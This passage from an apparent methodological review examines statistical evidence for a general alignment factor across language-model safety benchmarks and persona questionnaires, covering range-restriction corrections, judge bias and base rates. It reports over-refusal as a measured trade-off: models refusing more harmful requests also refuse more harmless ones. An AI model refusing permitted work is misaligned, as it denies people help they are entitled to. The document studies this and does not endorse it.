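Petrova and Burden stress that capability leaves nearly half of the factor unexplained. Some of the remainder may be noise in the factor scores, or an aspect of capability that the index measures badly. Adjusting for capability can also remove too much. If a company's careful training makes its models both more capable and better behaved, the adjustment removes part of that training's effect. And if capability improves many behaviours, it is a common cause of them, though a different one from good character.

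The link between capability and safety varies a lot with the choice of models. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026), an audit of safety benchmarks for AI agents, found a correlation of −0.45 between capability and misalignment in its first 21 models, but +0.07 in 19 models added later. Within companies, capability and safety were on average almost unrelated. Companies still differed after adjusting for capability, with effect sizes (on a scale from 0 to 1) of 0.34 for misalignment and 0.57 for resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. Adjusting for capability therefore doesn't remove the similarities between models from the same company.

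### One judge and one style of test

Every score in Petrova and Burden's main analysis comes from the same judge. The judge gives each transcript a single score, so a bad impression of one transcript can't lower several scores at once, as it could in Keough's audit. But a model has a recognisable tone in all its conversations, and if the judge is biased towards that tone, it may score the model higher on every behaviour.

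Petrova and Burden found that the judge's scores correlated at 0.84 with human ratings of 50 transcripts, and at 0.72 and 0.77 with the scores of two judges from other companies on about 450 transcripts. After adjusting for how strictly each judge scored, they also found that the judge showed almost no preference for Anthropic's models. These checks make it unlikely that the scores are mostly an artifact of one judge, but they don't rule out a preference that all the judges and human raters share. People and the judge often gave different reasons for similar verdicts. Their agreement about which faults a transcript contained was only 0.11 on a scale from 0 to 1, though Prolific's *Alignment Leaderboard*, the benchmark's public site, lists it as 0.33.

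The scenarios also share a style. Many test whether a model gives in to a user who keeps pushing, so a model that can hold its position over several turns would do well on sycophancy, boundary erosion and manipulation. Such a skill would be a real common cause, but a narrower one than general alignment. Petrova and Burden define corrigibility as accepting valid corrections, which requires a model to change its position, so corrigibility's low loading fits this explanation. The low loading is equally consistent with a ceiling effect in the corrigibility scores.

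OpenAI found much weaker correlations in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*. Across its models from o3 to GPT-5.5, a large set of alignment evaluations had an average rank correlation of 0.107. This was still above chance, since the average was at most 0.029 in 95% of random reshufflings. The first component also explained more of the variance than it did in shuffled data (28.2%, compared with 15 to 21%).

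Range restriction is one possible reason for the difference, since models from one company may differ less in whatever the good behaviours share, but it would have to be severe. If only the general part of the scores shrank, its standard deviation would have to fall to about a third of its original value for the average correlation to drop from 0.54 to 0.107. In Petrova and Burden's sample, the four OpenAI models have a standard deviation of 0.39 in overall scores, compared with 0.48 for all 24 models. That comparison is only suggestive because it includes GPT-4o, which is older than any model in OpenAI's analysis. Another possible reason is that OpenAI's evaluations came from many sources, with different formats and graders, so their scores have fewer measurement effects in common than scores that one judge gave for 37 behaviours.

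### When the tests include excessive refusal

A general factor also depends on which behaviours the researchers measure. Petrova and Burden's 37 behaviours do not include over-refusal, which means refusing harmless requests that look harmful, although their scoring does reward helpful answers.

In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) tested 192 models on eight safety benchmarks, and 134 of the models had complete enough data for a factor analysis. They scored the models on each benchmark using item response theory, which estimates a respondent's ability and each question's difficulty together. A single factor explained 47% of the variance in these scores but fitted the correlations badly. Three factors explained 77% and fitted well. Scores on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, two collections of harmful requests, correlated at 0.89 with each other, and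 both correlated at between −0.67 and −0.77 with the score for answering harmless requests. Models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones, so the best model on one kind of test often did poorly on the other.

This is good evidence against a single dimension on which safer models are better at everything. It is less certain that the three factors are traits, because each one groups benchmarks with similar scoring methods.

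| Factor | Benchmarks | How the benchmarks score answers |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal strictness | HarmBench, SORRY-Bench, AHB, OR-Bench-Hard (reversed) | A language model as judge |
| Truthfulness | TruthfulQA, Do-Not-Answer | Smaller trained scoring models |
| Contextual harm | AdvBench, Health-ORSC | Matching of set phrases |

AdvBench and Do-Not-Answer consist mainly of harmful requests, but neither belongs to the same factor as the other benchmarks of that kind. Scoring method may be part of the reason, since Desai and colleagues found that it predicts which benchmarks agree. The trade-off with over-refusal is less likely to be an effect of scoring method, because the benchmarks on both sides of it use language models as judges.

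A high average correlation is also compatible with several factors. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes an earlier analysis of capability tests that found three factors (comprehension, language modelling and reasoning) despite an average correlation of 0.56 between the tests. That average is slightly higher than the 0.54 between Petrova and Burden's behaviours.

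### What remains of the general factor

Petrova and Burden state several of these limits themselves. They write that 24 models are too few for a stable analysis of 37 behaviours, that some scores are near the ceiling, and that judges may share blind spots. They also ask for a replication with more models. Prolific, where both work, published a summary of the paper that says alignment "behaves as a unified construct" and mentions none of this.

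The positive correlations themselves are hard to dismiss. They are too strong to be due to chance, they persist to some extent within open models and within closed models, and a rough adjustment for capability lowers them without removing them. How far they extend to other tests and sets of models is much less clear.

Petrova and Burden suggest three uses for the factor. Evaluators could test fewer behaviours, they could predict how a model will do on untested ones, and developers might find that training one behaviour improves others. The first two need only a correlation that holds up in new models. Strategic deception shares 93% of its variance (0.963²) with the first component, but this probably overstates how well it could stand in for the whole benchmark, because strategic deception is part of the component and has the highest of 37 loadings in a small sample. The third use requires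 a common cause, which correlations alone can't establish.

### Questionnaire scores from 244 models

Zierahn and colleagues studied ten times as many models, 244 from 49 families, using a Big Five questionnaire with items they had adapted for language models. Differences between models made up only 3% of the total variance in scores, yet the correlations between traits were even stronger. Four of the five traits merged into one, with correlations of 0.92 or more.

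The 3% is a share of variance, not a 3% difference between models' scores. The other 97% lies within models and could include differences between items, prompts or repeated answers. A similar figure for Petrova and Burden's benchmark is about 12%, which is the variance of the models' overall scores (0.23) divided by the variance of single scores in the sample they used to compare judges (1.93). So even on a benchmark where most pairs of models differ significantly, most of the variation in single scores does not come from general differences between models.

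What counts as one score affects how surprising it is to find correlations of 0.92 alongside such small differences. If the 3% refers to single answers, a trait score that averages many answers can still be fairly reliable. The table shows the reliability of such a score, assuming the remaining 97% is independent noise.

| Answers averaged per trait | Reliability of the model's score |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03 |
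| 10 | 0.24 |
| 60 | 0.65 |
| 300 | 0.90 |

These values are probably too low for single answers, because some of the 97% would come from items that all models rate high or low, and that variance doesn't add noise to comparisons between models. But if the 3% refers to trait scores already averaged over items, the first row applies. The correlation across models between two such scores from separate runs could then be at most about 0.03, even if the underlying traits were identical. A correlation of 0.92 would have to come from something that shifts several trait scores together within a model, such as the wording of a prompt, or from a statistical model that removes noise before estimating the correlation.

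In their abstract, Zierahn and colleagues don't specify the level at which they computed the correlations. Their conclusion that the questionnaire fails to recover the five human traits holds either way, but a claim that the 244 models differ along one personality dimension would need correlations computed between models.

Even those correlations could have several explanations. If they pool base models with their instruct versions, the shift towards desirable traits after post-training would by itself make those traits correlate. A response bias like the one Meyer and colleagues found could strengthen the correlations if most of the adapted items are keyed in the same direction. Computing the correlations separately for base and instruct models would remove the effect of pooling, but a response bias within either group would remain.

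## Checking for and correcting restriction in data already collected

Readers can judge a correlation between traits much better if the study also reports, for each trait, the standard deviation, the part of the scale that the scores cover, the shares of respondents at the lowest and highest possible scores, and the reliability of the differences between respondents. Without that reliability, as in Petrova and Burden's benchmark, readers can't tell whether a low loading reflects noise or a behaviour that is really distinct from the others.

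### Variance checks in one study

Kocielnik and colleagues report most of these numbers for their two kinds of self-report, the Big Five questionnaire and the questions about attitudes and intentions. Each of their 11 models answered both sets of questions under 27 settings of temperature, random seed and system prompt, and again as 30 personas. The table gives ranges across traits and tasks.

| Scores | Part of scale used | At lowest score | At highest score | Variance between models |
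|---|---|---|---|---|
| Big Five, settings | 17–62% | 0% | 0% | 24–52% |
| Attitudes and intentions, settings | 39–100% | 0–3% | 0–24% | 12–66% |
| Big Five, personas | 53–78% | 0% | 0.3–48% | 28–42% |
| Attitudes and intentions, personas | 50–100% | 0–5% | 0–22% | 9–59% |

When the settings varied, the Big Five scores barely predicted behaviour. On three of the four tasks, the best correlations were only 0.06 to 0.07. Kocielnik and colleagues conclude that a lack of variance can't explain this, since no Big Five score was at the floor or ceiling and the models clearly differed. But the correlations with behaviour are within models, and differences between models don't show that a single model's scores vary reliably. Their data on repeated questionnaires address this more directly.

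| Trait | SD within a model, settings | SD within a model, personas | Reliability, settings | Reliability, personas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.01 | 0.61 |
| Extraversion | 0.15 | 0.19 | 0.02 | 0.33 |
| Agreeableness | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.07 | 0.17 |
| Neuroticism | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.10 | 0.14 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.14 | 0.17 | 0.03 | 0.06 |

*Has Automated Essay Scoring Reached Sufficient Accuracy?* (2026) shows that a score's expected correlation with anything else can't exceed the square root of the score's reliability. Across settings, even neuroticism could therefore correlate with perfectly measured behaviour at no more than about 0.32, and conscientiousness at no more than 0.17. Noise alone could explain the missing correlations when the questionnaire and the task were in separate conversations.

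This limit doesn't apply when both took place in the same conversation, because a model can act on an answer that it gave by chance. In that case, the agreement among a questionnaire's items matters instead. Cronbach's alpha averaged 0.61 to 0.72 for four traits and 0.24 for extraversion. Much of the low value came from GPT-4o mini, because its answers hardly varied between settings. Without that model, the average for extraversion is 0.63 in the paper's table and 0.50 in its text. Averages across models can hide a case like this, so a study should report these checks for each model.

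The persona data support Kocielnik and colleagues' conclusion better. Openness was fairly reliable across personas, but its correlations with risk-taking, honesty and implicit bias in the same conversation were only 0.21, −0.08 and 0.09. Although 48% of openness scores were at the ceiling, that would lower a correlation of 0.6 only to about 0.5. The other four traits were too unreliable to support a strong conclusion about separate conversations.

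How much of a scale the scores cover can be misleading by itself. Scores for changes in confidence covered only 13% of their scale, yet 83% of their variance lay between models. Scores on the sycophancy task covered the whole scale when two conditions were pooled, but in one condition 99.7% of them were at the floor. In that condition, models first answered questions about a policy of independent judgment, and then almost never gave in to a conflicting opinion. Scores covered the full range in the other condition, where the questions were about deferring when uncertain.

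The correlation of 0.47 between stated intentions and sycophancy pools scores from the two policies. When Kocielnik and colleagues subtracted each setting's scores under one policy from its scores under the other, the differences correlated at −0.02. The 0.47 therefore seems to come from the contrast between the policies, which a check on the pooled scores would not reveal.

### When almost every output has the trait

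Suppose a judge marks 95 of 100 outputs as honest and 95 as cautious. If the traits were unrelated, 0.95 × 0.95 × 100, or 90.25 outputs, would be expected to have both. Finding both traits in 90% of outputs is therefore no evidence of a connection. Base-rate adjustment compares the observed number with the number expected by chance. When both traits are equally common, the phi coefficient is

phi = (observed share with both − expected share) / (p × (1 − p))

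If 93 outputs have both traits, phi is (0.93 − 0.9025) / 0.0475, or 0.58. If 92 do, phi is 0.37, so one judging error can turn a moderate correlation into a strong one.

The next table compares phi with three alternatives. The last two rows use traits that are present in 95 and 70 outputs.

| Outputs with each trait | Outputs with both | Phi | Phi / maximum | Odds ratio | Tetrachoric correlation |
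|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95 and 95 | 91 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 5.7 | 0.42 |
| 95 and 95 | 92 | 0.37 | 0.37 | 20 | 0.71 |
| 95 and 95 | 93 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 70 | 0.88 |
| 95 and 70 | 69 | 0.25 | 0.71 | 11 | 0.59 |
| 95 and 70 | 70 | 0.35 | 1 | infinite | 1 |

Phi is the correlation between the yes/no results as recorded. It is the right choice for predicting one result from the other in similar outputs, but it depends on how common the traits are. When phi is positive, dividing it by its maximum gives Loevinger's H. Dividing by the maximum assumes that the limit set by unequal base rates is only an artifact to be removed.

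The odds ratio divides the odds of caution among honest outputs by the odds among dishonest ones. It requires no assumption about an underlying scale, and it stays the same if a researcher samples more dishonest outputs, but it can change with the pass marks. If two normally distributed traits correlate at 0.6, the odds ratio is 5.7 when half the outputs pass each test, but about 11 when 95% pass one and 70% pass the other.

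A tetrachoric correlation assumes that each yes/no result comes from applying a threshold to a normally distributed trait, and estimates the correlation between those traits. *A Practical Upper Bound on Selection Bias Effects in Medical Prediction Models* (2026) uses the same model in reverse. To simulate yes/no variables with a chosen correlation, it searches numerically for the correlation that the underlying normal variables need. The assumption of underlying normal traits is doubtful if the failures are of a different kind from the other outputs. For example, three answers that were cut off halfway might fail on both honesty and caution, which would produce a high tetrachoric correlation without any common disposition.

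None of these measures adds information about rare failures. If the traits were unrelated, three or more of 100 outputs would lack both only about 0.06% of the time, so 93 outputs with both traits are good evidence of some association. The strength of that association is much less certain, since the usual 95% interval for the odds ratio of 70 runs from about 7 to 680. If only 90 outputs had both traits, none would lack both, so the odds ratio would be 0 and the tetrachoric correlation would be −1, while phi would be −0.05. Collecting more outputs from prompts that often cause failures would help more than using a different coefficient.

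### Thorndike's correction for direct selection

Correcting for range restriction estimates the correlation in a wider group of respondents, while correcting for noise, rounding or ceilings estimates the correlation that better measurement of the same respondents would give.

The best-known corrections for range restriction are three equations from a 1949 book by the psychologist Robert Thorndike, according to Le and Schmidt (2006). The one for direct selection reverses the selection formula, with u again the fraction of the standard deviation that remains:

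R = (r / u) / √(1 − r² + r² / u²)

With r = 0.35 and u = 0.5, the corrected correlation is 0.70 / √(1 − 0.12 + 0.49), or 0.60. Like the selection formula, the correction assumes that the relationship is linear and that the scatter around the line is constant. A ceiling violates both assumptions, because the line flattens and the scatter shrinks near the top of the scale.

Thorndike's evidence that restriction matters came from the Second World War, when the US Army let 1,036 men into pilot training whatever their aptitude scores. *Correction for Range Restriction* (Carretta and Ree, 2021) reports that one test correlated negatively with training success among the men who would have met later standards, but positively among all the men. It also cites a study of 147,288 US Navy enlistment test scores, in which corrected correlations were always closer to the full-group values than uncorrected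 ones, though less so under very strict selection. Both studies compared a full group with people selected from it, so they provide little evidence about training that changes the respondents.

The correction also magnifies sampling error. If the correlation of 0.35 came from 24 models, its 95% interval would be about −0.06 to 0.66. After correction, the interval would be −0.12 to 0.87, even if u is known exactly. Carretta and Ree's report has a more extreme, invented example, in which an entrance test correlates with grades at 0.05 among 61 physics students and the corrected value is 0.41. They conclude that the test is valid for physics students. For the formula to give 0.41, the full group's standard deviation must be about nine times that of the physics students, and the corrected interval then runs from −0.88 to 0.94.

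### Selection on several traits

The direct formula fails badly when cases were selected on the sum of the two traits. Sackett, Lievens and colleagues (2007), in *A cautionary note on the effects of range restriction on predictor intercorrelations*, simulated two traits that correlated at 0.50 and kept the half of cases with the highest totals. The correlation fell to 0.05, and the direct formula raised it only to 0.07. The formula did much better when they selected on one trait and then on the other, raising the correlation from 0.35 to 0.48.

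The multivariate correction, which the statistician D. N. Lawley developed from Pearson's work in 1943, can deal with selection on totals. It requires the variances and covariances of the selection variables in the full group. The researcher first estimates, in the selected group, the slopes B that predict the other traits from the selection variables, and then calculates

full covariance = selected covariance + B × (change in the selection variables' covariance) × Bᵀ

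where Bᵀ is B with its rows and columns exchanged. With one selection variable, the added term is simply the product of the two slopes and the change in variance. For example, take the two unrelated traits from earlier, whose covariance became −0.32 after selection on an above-average total. The total had a variance of 2 before selection and 0.72 after, and each trait has a slope of 0.5 on the total. The corrected covariance is −0.32 + 0.5 × 0.5 × 1.28, or 0, which is the right answer.

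Sackett and colleagues also applied the method to 1,787 students who had passed a Belgian admission test for medicine and dentistry. Among these students, science knowledge and cognitive ability correlated at 0.13. The multivariate correction raised this to 0.46, while the direct formula raised it to 0.16. They could use the multivariate correction because they had the total scores that determined admission. A developer that recorded the average safety scores of all its candidate models could do the same, but outside researchers usually can't.

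Some formulas try to manage without the selection variable. Carretta and Ree describe one that Bryant and Gokhale published in 1972:

R = r × u₁ × u₂ + √((1 − u₁²)(1 − u₂²))

Here u₁ and u₂ are the fractions of the standard deviation that remain for each trait. The square root term restores the lost covariance, assuming that selection on a single variable reduced both variances and pushed the traits in the same direction. In the simulation by Sackett and colleagues, where each trait kept about 75% of its standard deviation, the formula corrects the observed correlation from 0.05 to 0.47, close to the true 0.50. Another correction, Case IV, assumes that the unobserved selection variable is unrelated to the outcome after controlling for the measured predictor. *Revisiting Case IV* argues that this assumption is untestable.

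Psychologists still disagree about how well such corrections work in practice. Carretta and Ree say that they usually correct too little, but Sackett, Zhang and colleagues argue in *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection* that reviews of hiring tests had systematically corrected too much. Their 2023 follow-up, *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings*, describes the revised estimates as often quite different. Both views can be right, since a formula that corrects too little with accurate inputs can correct too much if researchers overestimate the restriction.

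### Correcting for noise, coarse scales and ceilings

The correction for unreliability divides the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. *Correcting for attenuation due to measurement error* (Moss, 2019) attributes it to Charles Spearman, who published it in 1904. The reliabilities must come from the respondents in the study. In the earlier example, post-training lowered both reliabilities from 0.8 to 0.5 and the observed correlation to 0.30. Dividing by 0.5 recovers the true correlation of 0.60, while dividing by the old reliability of 0.8 would give only 0.38.

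The formula also assumes that the errors in the two scores are unrelated. If a judge's halo effect influences both scores, part of their correlation comes from that shared error, and dividing by the reliabilities makes that part larger. Sampling error can also push estimates above 1. Moss proposes wider intervals for small samples, where the usual ones contain the true value too rarely.

When a study corrects for both unreliability and range restriction, the order matters. Carretta and Ree advise correcting for range restriction first if selection used the observed scores, and for unreliability first if selection acted on the underlying trait. Post-training changes the model's behaviour and not just its recorded scores, so the correction for unreliability would come first.

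Polychoric correlations extend the tetrachoric model to scales with more than two answers. They assume that a normally distributed trait underlies each set of answers and that cut-offs divide it into the categories 1 to 5, so the distances between categories can be unequal. A factor analysis of polychoric correlations is less likely to separate easy items from hard ones based only on their averages.

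A censored-data factor model suits averaged scores with a ceiling. It treats a score at the maximum as "at least this high" and uses the exact values of lower scores. In the earlier example, where a ceiling lowered the correlation from 0.60 to 0.53, this method can recover the 0.60 if there is enough data and the traits are normally distributed. But if 90% of 24 models score the maximum, the estimate depends on the two or three that don't and on an assumption about unobserved differences among the rest.

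The assumption can also be wrong in principle, because a language model that never makes a forbidden tool call may have reached the real end of the trait, not just the end of the scale. A censored statistical model would still treat two such language models as if they could differ. These methods also don't undo range restriction, because even a perfect correction for the ceiling gives only the correlation among post-trained models.

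### Post-training changes the respondents

The main objection to using range restriction formulas here is that post-training changes the traits of every model rather than removing some models, and it can also change the regression line. The table applies two of the formulas to invented cases in which the correlation before training is known.

| Effect of training | r before | r after | SD kept | Direct formula | Bryant–Gokhale formula |
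|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halves the spread of two unrelated traits, each for its own reasons | 0 | 0 | 50% | 0 | 0.75 |
| Shrinks all differences by half | 0.35 | 0.35 | 50% | 0.60 | 0.84 |
| Mostly removes specific differences | 0.30 | 0.50 | 63% | 0.67 | 0.80 |
| Mostly removes general differences | 0.30 | 0.13 | 63% | 0.20 | 0.65 |

In the first row, the Bryant–Gokhale formula produces a correlation of 0.75 between two traits that were never related. In the third row, training raised the correlation, and both formulas raise it further, although the right correction would lower it. When the spread has fallen, the direct formula always moves a correlation away from zero, so it cannot be used to detect that training strengthened a correlation.

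The slope for predicting self-regulation from conscientiousness is steeper in Han and colleagues' instruct models, which is some evidence, though imprecise, that post-training changes the regression line. If post-training worked like selection on conscientiousness, this slope would stay the same, and if it worked like selection on self-regulation, the slope would be flatter.

A study could test the assumption by measuring the same models before and after post-training, but it could then calculate the correlation among the base models directly and would not need a formula to estimate it.

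### The choice of reference group

Even if the formula were valid, its result would depend on which group supplies the full standard deviation. The next table applies the direct formula to a correlation of 0.30 among post-trained respondents, using ratios from several studies. These studies measured different traits and different kinds of spread, so the table only illustrates how much the choice of group matters.

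| Reference group | Source of the ratio | SD kept (u) | Corrected correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned models | *Evaluation Drift in LLM Personality Induction*, Big Five | 0.67–0.85 | 0.35–0.42 |
| Base models | Han and colleagues, average for the Big Five | 0.60 | 0.46 |
| Personas | Kocielnik and colleagues, openness | 0.58 | 0.48 |
| Personas | Kocielnik and colleagues, agreeableness | 0.85 | 0.35 |
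| People | Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė, questionnaire items | 0.50 | 0.53 |

Each corrected correlation describes a different hypothetical group. With base models as the reference group, it estimates how the traits correlated before post-training. With personas, it estimates how the traits correlate across the characters a model can play, and the result depends on which characters the researcher wrote. People are the hardest reference group to justify, because assistants are not a selected sample of people and there is no reason to expect the two groups to share a regression line.

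Carretta and Ree recommend using the group one wants to draw conclusions about as the reference group. In their example, a law school wants to know how well a test predicts grades among its applicants, so the reference group is those applicants. Using everyone who took the test nationally would probably overcorrect. By the same rule, a study of whether honesty predicts caution in assistants on the market needs no correction for range restriction if its sample represents those assistants. A company that wants to know how its rejected candidate models differ from the ones it released needs data on the rejected models.

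### When to report a range or no estimate

When the data only narrow a correlation to a range of values, reporting that range is better than reporting a single number. If a paper reports only that 95% of outputs are honest and 95% are cautious, between 90% and 95% must be both, so the phi correlation lies between −0.05 and 1. If two traits are measured with equal reliability, known only to be between 0.5 and 0.8, an observed correlation of 0.30 corresponds to a true one of between 0.38 and 0.60, before allowing for sampling error. Readers should know when a range is too wide to support any useful conclusion.

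Sometimes no corrected estimate is justified. Across settings, the reliability of conscientiousness in Kocielnik and colleagues' data was 0.03, with a 95% interval from −0.03 to 0.09. Its correlation with honest behaviour in separate conversations was 0.07. Even if the behaviour was measured perfectly, the corrected correlation would be 0.23 at a reliability of 0.09, 0.40 at 0.03 and 0.99 at 0.005, and it would be undefined at zero or below. The data are therefore consistent with both a weak relationship and a nearly perfect one. A corrected estimate is also unjustified when a trait has the same score in every model, or when the correction needs the spread of a group that nobody has measured.

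Researchers can also choose the corrections that favour the results they want. *Predictive validities* (2009) criticises a report on the GRE, an American graduate admission test, for keeping a correction for range restriction, which raised the estimates, while setting aside one for overfitting. The overfitting correction had produced impossible negative values for a squared correlation, including −0.27. To prevent this, researchers can choose the corrections and reference group before seeing the results, and report each corrected correlation and its interval next to the uncorrected one.

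## Sampling personas to restore spread

A correction formula can't recover differences that nobody measured, but a researcher can collect new data with more spread. Persona sampling is an easy way to do this because a single model can play hundreds of characters.

### From persona text to a table of scores

The researcher writes a set of persona texts, each a few sentences long, describing for example a blunt, impulsive nurse. The model receives one persona text, a questionnaire item and an answer scale, and the researcher records either the answer it writes or the option it gives the highest probability. After doing this for every persona and item, the researcher reverses the scores of items worded against their trait and averages each persona's item scores for each trait. This produces a table with one row per persona and one column per trait, and the trait correlations are the correlations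 between its columns.

In the best-known early example, *Personality Traits in Large Language Models* (2023), Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues combined 50 short biographies with five ways of introducing an item and five ways of presenting the answer options, which gave 1,250 simulated respondents per model. Each respondent answered two Big Five questionnaires, with 300 and 44 items, and 11 related tests. Every item had its own prompt, so earlier answers couldn't influence later ones. A peer-reviewed version appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025 as *A psychometric framework for evaluating and shaping personality traits in large language models*.

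Instruction-tuned models gave much more consistent answers than base models. Reliabilities averaged in the mid to high 0.90s for Flan-PaLM 62B, an instruction-tuned Google model. For its base model, PaLM 62B, Cronbach's alpha ranged from −0.55 to 0.67. The questionnaire has items worded in both directions, so a response bias could explain the negative values.

Serapio-García and colleagues also correlated scores from one Big Five questionnaire with scores from the other. The table gives the average correlation for the same trait and for different traits. The values for different traits ignore the sign and are calculated from the reported gap between the two kinds of correlation.

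| Model | Same trait, base | Same trait, tuned | Different traits, base | Different traits, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM 62B | 0.05 | 0.87 | 0.29 | 0.46 |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.00 | 0.82 | 0.02 | 0.43 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 0.04 | 0.80 | 0.03 | 0.40 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.03 | 0.28 | 0.04 | 0.19 |

Correlations between different traits were larger in every tuned model, but this is poor evidence that tuning gave the traits a common cause. The base models' scores for the same trait hardly agreed between the two questionnaires, so correlations between different traits were unlikely to appear in those models.

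The 1,250 respondents are also not independent, because each biography appears 25 times with different wording around the items. If half the variance lies between biographies, the sample carries about as much information as 96 independent respondents. The biographies cover hobbies, food and family ("I like to remodel homes") but contain little about personality, so the model has to infer most of each character's traits.

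### Profiles of real employees

When personas are based on real people's profiles, researchers can compare the models' answers with the answers those people gave. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė used a 2020 survey of 263 employees in Lithuania, with 68 items on attitudes to change, engagement with work, engagement with change and work performance, grouped into 12 subscales. They gave each of 37 models the profiles of 100 of these employees. Each profile included details such as age, education, job level and sector, along with ratings of how much change the person's organisation was going through and how relevant that change was to them. The models filled in all 68 items at once, without seeing the person's answers.

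| Measure | Employees | Models |
|---|---|---|
| SD of performance items, relative to employees | 1 | 0.55 |
| SD of work engagement items, relative to employees | 1 | 0.47 |
| Answers at either end of the scale | 27% | about 5% |
| Answers at the midpoint | 21% | about 38% |
| Pairs of subscales that fail the discriminant-validity test | 33% | 67% |
| General factor's share of common variance, performance items | 45% | 58% |

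The SD ratios are for the median model, and the other model values are averages. The models' answers clustered near the middle of the scale, so a ceiling effect can't explain the lost spread. On all four questionnaires, the general factor's share was 8 to 12 percentage points higher in the models' data than in the employees' data.

The discriminant-validity test checks whether two subscales measure different things. It divides the average correlation between items from different subscales by the average correlation between items from the same subscale, and a pair fails if the ratio is above 0.85. Only one model, Qwen 3.5 397B, did as well as the employees, failing on 4 of 12 pairs. Mistral Large 3 and a Grok 4.1 Fast model failed on 11.

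Personas don't guarantee that every score will vary. In a smaller panel of 30 profiles with 20 repeats each, GPT-5.4 mini answered 2 to the item "I don't like changes" in 552 of 560 completed runs. Persona studies therefore need the same variance checks as other studies.

### Does a narrow range raise correlations?

Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė say that range restriction itself raises the correlations between items, because less variance leaves less to disagree about. But correlations stay the same if all differences shrink equally, and selecting respondents from a narrower range usually lowers them. Some other process must have raised the correlations here.

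The discriminant-validity test gives a clue. Suppose the variance of each item consists of a part g that all items in the questionnaire share, a part s that only items in the same subscale share, and a remainder e. Items from different subscales then correlate at g / (g + s + e), and items from the same subscale at (g + s) / (g + s + e). The ratio between the two is

g / (g + s)

The remainder cancels out, so less noise can raise Cronbach's alpha and all the correlations between items, but it can't make two subscales fail the test. They begin to fail only if differences specific to a subscale shrink more than the differences all subscales share.

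The general factor's share of common variance is the same ratio for a whole questionnaire, so the performance items allow a rough calculation. Their variance fell to about 30% of the human value (0.55²). If the common variance fell by the same proportion, the general part kept about 39% of its original variance and the subscale parts about 23%.

This could happen if a model gives each profile its most typical answer, even though people with identical profiles answer differently. Suppose two traits each correlate at 0.3 with the same profile field, such as job level, and are otherwise unrelated. The next table shows what happens if a model reproduces the field's effect correctly but keeps only part of the remaining differences between people.

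| Remaining differences kept (as SD) | SD of each trait | Correlation between the traits |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.00 | 0.09 |
| 50% | 0.56 | 0.28 |
| 25% | 0.38 | 0.61 |
| 0% | 0.30 | 1.00 |

When the total SD falls to 0.56, close to the ratio for the performance items, the correlation triples. In this example, specific variance shrinks faster than general variance.

Two of the study's other results fit this explanation. On the item about disliking change, a model's repeated answers for the same profile had an average SD of only 0.21, compared with 0.83 between the 30 people. Differences between groups of people also largely carried over to the models' scores. When Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė switched a profile between manager and non-manager and changed nothing else, subscale scores moved by an average of 0.49 human SDs, compared with a real difference of 0.46 between managers and other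 employees. Changing education moved scores by 0.33, compared with a real difference of 0.44, although only 15 people in the survey had no more than secondary education.

Models can also exaggerate the effect of a profile field. Employees who found the changes at work less relevant to them disliked change slightly more, with a correlation of −0.14. In the models' answers, this correlation averaged −0.72. Two items that each correlated at 0.72 with the same field would correlate at about 0.52 for that reason alone. The models' answers about disliking change correlated on average at only 0.05 with those of the people whose profiles they had received. The personas restored some spread, but it didn't match the differences between the real people.

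The paper suggests two processes of its own. A model may reduce a detailed persona to one direction, such as "hardworking", and answer every subscale accordingly. Or it may settle on an answer early, such as 4 for positive statements, and reuse it for similar items. Both are presented as hypotheses, because the paper calculates subscale statistics only for questionnaires answered in one go. Asking about each subscale in a separate conversation would help distinguish them, since the model would keep the same persona but could no longer copy answers from one subscale to another. The paper splits up the questionnaire for five models, but uses those runs only to measure how far the scores shifted.

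Their data give another, weaker reason to doubt that a narrow range causes the high correlations. Across the 37 models, the published tables show almost no correlation (about −0.1) between how much a model compressed its answers and how many pairs of subscales failed the test. Telling six models to use the full scale and vary like real people widened their answers but did not bring the correlations closer to those of humans. However, both comparisons measure how much one respondent's answers vary from item to item, whereas correlations depend on how much respondents differ from each other.

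A response bias is probably not the main cause either. On the two questionnaires with items worded in both directions, answers to the two kinds of item correlated negatively, as they should, in all 31 models tested, with an average of −0.52. Meyer and colleagues found positive correlations, but they compared different models. If a bias raises every persona's answers by the same amount, it doesn't affect correlations within that model. A bias that varies between personas would still affect them, and so would pooling personas from several models.

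### What correlations across personas measure

A correlation between honesty and caution across personas has two sources. The persona texts may already combine the traits, for example if the researcher writes mostly saints and villains. The model also fills in whatever the texts leave out, using what it has learned about which traits go together.

Hsu, Chou and Chen studied the second source in *Tracing Psychometric Inference in Large Language Models*. They gave 14 models the answers of 272 real people on one psychological scale and had the models predict each person's answers on six others. The predictions reproduced the human pattern of correlations between scales, but the correlations were generally stronger than in the human data, even after a correction for measurement noise.

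Typical answers could also explain this. If two traits correlate at 0.3 in people, the best guess for the second trait, given only the first, is a straight-line function of the first. These guesses have less than a third of the real spread but correlate perfectly with the first trait. The noise correction doesn't help, because the missing spread comes from real differences between people.

Hsu and colleagues also found that the internal representations of large instruct models, but not base models, are arranged in a way that matches the relations between the scales. Models with a closer match exaggerated the correlations more (r = 0.68). With 14 models, the standard 95% confidence interval is about 0.23 to 0.89. The finding suggests that the correlations come partly from learned associations between traits, not only from habits of filling in questionnaires.

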